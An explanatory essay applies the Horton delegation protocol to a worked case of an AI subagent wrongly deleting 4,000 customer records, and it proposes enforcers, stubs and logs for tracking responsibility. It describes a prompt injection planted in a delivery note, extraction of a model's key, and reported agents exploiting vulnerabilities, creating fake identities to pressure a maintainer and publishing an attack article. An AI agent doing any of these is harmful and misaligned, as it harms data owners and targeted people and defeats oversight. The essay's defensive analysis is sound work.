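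Carol's company keeps its customers' details in a database, C. She has hired Alice's marketing firm to prepare a mailing and given Alice's orchestrator, A, access to the database. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a job into parts and assigns them to other agents. A asks B, a subagent that Bob's company runs, to remove duplicate entries. B deletes 4,000 records, many of which belong to different customers with similar names.

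### The same deletion under three arrangements

The simplest way for A to share the database is to give B the key that Carol issued to Alice. This brings back the problem of the shared capability. Carol's log shows 4,000 deletions under Alice's key, whichever agent made them, and cancelling the key stops both B and the mailing.

Alternatively, A keeps the key, and B sends it requests such as "delete record 1042" to pass on. Carol's log looks the same as before, but Alice can now record who asked for each deletion, and she can stop B without losing her own access. If an ordinary program forwards the requests, it copies each one and logs where it came from. If the orchestrating model forwards them, it might notice that something is odd and refuse. But it also writes a new request based on B's message, and may combine several deletions or get a number wrong. Alice may then not be able to tell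 whether B or her own model chose a particular record.

Under Horton, A shares the database through an introduction. A language model produces only text, so it can't hold a reference as a program object does. The software around the model would have to hold the references and give the model a label for each:

```
# what the orchestrating model writes
removeDuplicates(agent: "cleaner", data: "customers")

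# what the software around it does
b = references["cleaner"]      # P1, Alice's proxy for B
c = references["customers"]    # P2, Alice's proxy for C
b.removeDuplicates(c)
```

The last line has the same form as `b.foo(c)`, so the protocol runs as it did for the wiki page. Carol makes a stub, S3, in Bob's name, and B receives a label for Bob's proxy, P3. The agents would need a complete implementation of Horton, because the short published code can't pass on a record number or return a record.

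| | Agents share a key | Orchestrator forwards | Horton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party Carol's log names for the deletions | Alice | Alice | Bob |
| How Carol learns that Bob took part | Alice tells her | Alice tells her | The introduction at S2 |
| What Carol can shut off | Everything that uses the key | All of Alice's access | Bob's access alone |
| What Alice can shut off | Everything, by replacing the key | Bob's access alone | Nothing of Bob's, unless Carol agrees |

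Carol should shut off Bob but not Alice only if she knows that he is independent of Alice. She can check this more easily for an established company than for a stranger on a wiki, because she can ask the company for its Who and compare it with the one in her log.

S3 also stays open after B has finished the job. Bucci calls it "ghost execution" when valid credentials keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended. If another of Bob's subagents found P3 six months later, its deletions would still succeed. Carol could prevent this by giving S3 an expiry date, but the published code doesn't include one.

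None of the three arrangements restores the deleted records. Horton's reactive side depends on Carol limiting the agents to damage she can repair, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives deleting a database as an example of an irreversible action. Carol could make deletion reversible by having "delete" hide a record for a month before erasing it, and by keeping hidden records where no agent can reach them. The hidden records would serve the same purpose as the wiki's page history.

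Speed is also a problem. Bucci and colleagues argue that agents make different kinds of mistakes from people, faster and on a different scale, and that reactive systems designed for human error can't keep up. If Carol reads her log once a day, B will have deleted all 4,000 records long before she sees the first entry. S3 could instead count deletions and, after 50 in an hour, hold the rest until one of Carol's employees approves them. Since S3 serves only Bob, the limit wouldn't slow Alice down.

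### Keeping the Be object away from the model

Whoever holds Bob's Be object counts as Bob, so it matters where his company keeps the object. Bucci and colleagues doubt that a language-model agent can protect a secret from a more elaborate version of the prompt "Tell me your private key", and they leave open whether anyone will ever build one that can.

Suppose B's model can read the Be, perhaps because the key is in its instructions or in a file it can open. An outsider who talks the model into revealing the key can then open any gift that anyone seals for Bob. Carol's log and the logs of Bob's other customers would record the outsider's requests under Bob's name. According to Bucci, the oversight and audit systems never register the moment when an attacker obtains an agent's credentials in this way.

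The Be therefore has to sit in the software around the model, together with Bob's proxies and stubs. The model could then reveal only the label "customers", which nobody can use outside that software. B must also have no way to read the Be. If B can run commands on the machine that holds the Be, it may be able to read it from memory or a settings file, so a separate machine would be safer. Bucci mentions documented cases in which agents found and exploited system vulnerabilities to exceed their authorization.

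Karp has proposed a component that could do this job, the Agent Policy Enforcer (APE). In their draft, Bucci and colleagues suggest it for a prototype. Karp assumes that giving an agent an identity makes no sense, because it can't keep secrets and doesn't live long enough. The enforcer is an ordinary program, with no AI in it, that controls what the agent may do. In one version, the agent has no secrets of its own and must ask the enforcer to use secrets on its behalf. In an extreme version, the agent can communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer, which can block dangerous requests.

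The draft doesn't connect the enforcer with Horton, but the two would fit together easily:

```
B's model -> Bob's enforcer (beBob, P3, rules, log) -> S3 -> C
```

The enforcer would apply Bob's rules where P3 checks outgoing requests. It might refuse to delete a record unless another record has the same email address. The extreme version suits Horton better because, under the milder one, B can still use services that require no secret. B could then post customers' details on a public website without leaving a trace in Bob's log.

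Keeping the Be out of the model's reach protects Bob from outsiders who want to act in his name, but B can still ask the enforcer to do something harmful that the rules allow. Carol is in a better position because S3 and its limits belong to her, so she doesn't have to rely on Bob's enforcer or even know whether he has one.

### One identity for the operator

In Horton, a Who can stand for a person or company together with all their software, so agents don't need identities of their own. One Who could cover every subagent that Bob's company runs.

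Bob may still want to tell his subagents apart. If he has 300 running at once, each for a few seconds, a complaint from Carol about "Bob" doesn't show him which one deleted the records, which model it used or what instructions it had. With a separate Who for each subagent, he could find the right one in his files and shut it off without stopping the others.

Carol would learn little from the 300 names, because only Bob has vouched for them and she would treat them all as Bob. Bucci and colleagues make the point with a rear-end collision at a traffic light, where the driver in front doesn't care about the other car's identification number. Similarly, an agent's identifier might help a victim stop that one agent, but a malicious party can start a new one that behaves the same way.

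Agents can also create the extra identities themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations, partly by creating fake online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer (reported in Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

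Separate identities would also make more work for Carol. Each subagent would need its own introduction, and three of the four calls in an introduction involve her. Introducing 300 subagents would therefore involve her in 900 calls, compared with none if they all use P3. Her log would fill with names that nobody will use again.

Bob could get most of the benefit by having his enforcer attach a task number to each request. Carol would log the number without knowing what it means and quote it when she complains. Bucci and colleagues describe a task that takes a few seconds every hour, with a new agent each time, and leave open whether all these agents have the same identity. Task numbers would settle this under Horton, since the agents could share Bob's Who and each have a different number. The numbers would help Carol only as far as Bob is honest about them, but she needs only his Who to suspend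 him.

A lasting identity doesn't guarantee lasting behaviour either. In April 2026, a contributor to a W3C mailing list who signed as Morrow suggested recording an agent's state when it receives a delegation and checking later that it hasn't changed too much. Karp replied that people also change, for example after a sleepless night or a fight with a spouse, and that others adjust their trust in them. But a person persists, whereas an operator can shut an agent down and start a different model under the same identity. Karp concluded that trust lies with the human who gave the agent its task. If Bob replaces B's model overnight, Carol won't see the change in her log, and Bob is still the person she has to deal with.

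### Three objections to tracking responsibility

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops specifications for digital identity, has published several drafts on delegation to AI agents. Although Karp edited or contributed to them, they contain some of the strongest doubts about whether tracking responsibility is worth the effort.

Bucci and colleagues write that an agent that exists for minutes or seconds can never be the responsible party. Hundreds of agents may be gone by the time a system has logged what they did. Responsibility could fall on whoever gave the agent its task, or perhaps on those who provide the model and the tools. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, add a reason unrelated to lifespan: an automated system has no authority of its own and can only exercise authority that a person or organisation has granted.

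This objection applies to logs that name agents. Carol's log names Bob's company, which will presumably last longer than an agent. Bucci and colleagues also say that attaching the task-giver's name to the agent isn't reliable enough, because the agent is clever and unpredictable, so the name has to be kept where the agent can't reach it. Horton meets this condition quite well, since S3 stores Bob's Who on Carol's side and B never handles it.

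The company that provides B's model won't appear in Carol's log, but it could appear in Bob's. If Bob's software calls the model through a Horton proxy, the proxy stores the provider's Who as the party responsible for serving the model's answers, including the instruction to delete record 1042.

The second objection is that nobody can punish an agent. Bucci and colleagues ask whether a language-model agent would care if someone fired it. They conclude that the inability to punish agents "practically eliminates any benefit from responsibility tracking", especially for short-lived agents.

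That seems too strong, because Carol closes S3 to protect the rest of her records, not as a punishment, and closing it works whether or not B cares. A replacement for B wouldn't regain access, because it would have to reach the database through a stub in Bob's name, and Carol has blocked Bob. A new identity wouldn't help Bob much either, since Carol would hold whoever introduced it responsible.

Tracing the deletions to an operator also makes punishment possible again. Bucci writes in his own draft that an agent can't be sanctioned, but the person or institution behind it can. Bob, for example, can lose a contract. Bucci and colleagues expect a company whose agents often get "fired" to try to improve them, though they add that attempts to make models behave better have had only modest success. It is easier for Bob to give his enforcer stricter rules, which work even if the model doesn't improve.

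The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) shows what can happen when nobody can find an agent's operator. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an angry article attacking the maintainer's character. The maintainer could easily close the code request but didn't know whose agent it was, and the operator came forward only later. Horton couldn't have stopped the article, since nobody needs the maintainer's permission to publish on the web. If the agent had reached the project through a Horton introduction, the maintainer would at least have had a named party to complain to.

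In the third objection, Bucci and colleagues say that it doesn't seem fair to hold the author of the first prompt responsible, because an agent can do something unsavoury while carrying out an innocuous prompt. For example, if one of Alice's employees typed "get the customer list ready for the spring mailing", the employee would not have asked anyone to delete a customer.

Carol's log names Alice for the introduction and Bob for the deletions, but Horton doesn't record the employee. This seems fairer, since Bob's company chose B's model, instructions and limits, and Alice chose Bob, while the employee chose only the words. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation puts people with no real control into a chain of delegation to absorb the liability. Blaming the employee would come close to creating one.

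The objection is harder to answer when the same person writes the prompt and operates the agent, as when somebody runs an agent at home and asks it to tidy up a shared address book. The log will name that person as responsible for something they neither wanted nor expected. Carol still has good reason to suspend their access until the agent is under control. Whether they should also pay for the damage depends on how careful they were, which the log does not record.

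### What happens when Carol forbids delegation

Carol might decide she does not want Bob's agents in her database and refuse any introduction Alice requests. Karp argues in his article on blocking delegation that such rules make a system less secure and destroy the record of responsibility.

One of his examples also involves a database. Someone has permission to query and update it, but not to delegate any further. They want to run a query with a program they only half trust. The safe way would be to delegate only the query permission, but that isn't allowed, so they are tempted to give the program their own credential. If they do, the program can also update the database in their name, and the log won't show which of them made a change.

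Limits on the length of a delegation chain cause similar trouble. Karp writes that a limit of three delegations may work for everyone until one company adds a security check as an extra step without telling the others. Whoever sets the limit would have to know how every other company organises its work.

Agents probably make this worse. Bucci and colleagues say that agents have gotten around rules to complete their tasks, and are much more likely than people to share credentials because threats of punishment are unlikely to deter them. If Carol refuses to make a stub for Bob, the orchestrator still has duplicates to remove and a subagent that can find them.

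Keeping secrets away from the model means the orchestrator has no key to give B. It can still forward B's requests, though, and Alice's enforcer would have difficulty preventing this, because "Delete record 1042" looks the same whether the orchestrator chose the record or copied the number from B's message. If Carol refused the introduction and the orchestrator forwarded the requests, she would be in the situation shown in the second column of the table, with 4,000 deletions under Alice's name and no mention of Bob. She would learn more and have more control if she allowed the introduction and limited what S3 accepts.

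Refusing can still make sense if the customers' details must not reach Bob at all, for instance because Carol has promised the customers that. But the refusal is then mainly a request to Alice, because Bucci and colleagues say that only the most restrictive environments can prevent people from forwarding requests or sharing credentials.

### When an outsider's text steers Bob's agent

In the example so far, B deleted the records by mistake. Now suppose that one of Carol's customers wrote in an order's delivery notes that all records from before 2025 are test data and that whoever is cleaning the database should delete them. B reads the note while comparing entries, takes it for an instruction and follows it.

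Every check in Horton succeeds, because Alice introduced Bob properly, the stub is genuine, and the requests come from Bob's side. Carol logs the deletion of the records under Bob's name, without mentioning the customer. Bucci describes this as an attack in which the authority is valid but the action is not. He calls it "Confused deputy 2.0", after an older problem in which someone tricks a program into misusing its own permissions.

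The entry is correct under Horton, because Bob is responsible for what his side sends, and he chose to run an agent that obeys text it finds in a delivery note. Carol is right to suspend him at once, since B might obey the next such note. But the log doesn't show who wanted the records gone, and she will blame the wrong party if she assumes it does.

Bob's log may help find the right one. P3 stores Carol's Who as the party responsible for serving B's requests, and the note was part of what she served. If Bob's software keeps the answers as well as the requests, he can show Carol which record contained the instruction, and she can look up which customer wrote it. They would still have to establish that this text caused the deletions, rather than something else B had read. If B had found the instruction on a website outside Horton, neither log would contain it, unless Bob used the extreme version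 of the enforcer and it kept a copy of everything that passed through.

The attack also gives outsiders a way to harm Bob. A competitor could become Carol's customer, plant a note, and wait for Carol to suspend Bob. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "agent traps" for instructions hidden in material that agents read. They want audits to distinguish an agent that failed at its task from one that followed malicious directions. Carol can't tell the two apart from Horton's logs, so she should be quick to suspend Bob but fairly quick to let him back in once he has shown her the note and explained what he has changed.

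### Responsibility gaps in long chains

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind look at the same kind of chain from the user's end. A user gives a task to a personal assistant, which delegates part of it to another agent, and so on. They say that expecting the user to check an agent many steps away may be neither feasible nor reasonable. The result may be an "accountability vacuum".

One proposal is that responsibility should follow the contracts. If Bob passes part of the job to Dave and Dave's agent ruins it, Alice holds Bob liable, and Bob seeks compensation from Dave. Alice can't pursue Dave directly because she has no agreement with him. Horton, by contrast, lets Carol suspend Dave without having a contract with him, because he needs a stub from her to reach the database.

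Horton does less for Alice, whose position is closer to the user's. Her proxy shows that she introduced Bob, but when Bob introduces Dave, the request goes from Bob to Carol, and Alice doesn't learn of it unless one of them tells her. The vacuum therefore remains at Alice's end of the chain, which is the end that worries Tomašev and colleagues most.

The proposed remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain that the parties agree on in advance. An agent that reaches it must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human who started the task for new authority.

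Bob could match the first option under Horton by forwarding Dave's requests instead of introducing him. Carol's log would then record Bob as responsible for whatever Dave's agent does, which is what Bob agreed to. For the second option, Bob's enforcer could stop before any introduction and send Alice a question. Horton has no message for this, so the companies would have to add one.

They would also have to keep the questions rare. Bucci and colleagues describe "May I?" fatigue, in which users see so many requests for permission that they click OK without thinking, and eventually grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions. Asking Alice about every subagent would soon cause this fatigue. It would be better to ask her only when a new company enters the chain, or when an agent is about to do something irreversible.

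Tomašev and colleagues also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom and, for completed work, signed receipts that the signer can't later disown. Horton omits such receipts by design, so Carol would also need signed requests from Bob if she expected to argue in court over the cost of restoring 4,000 records.
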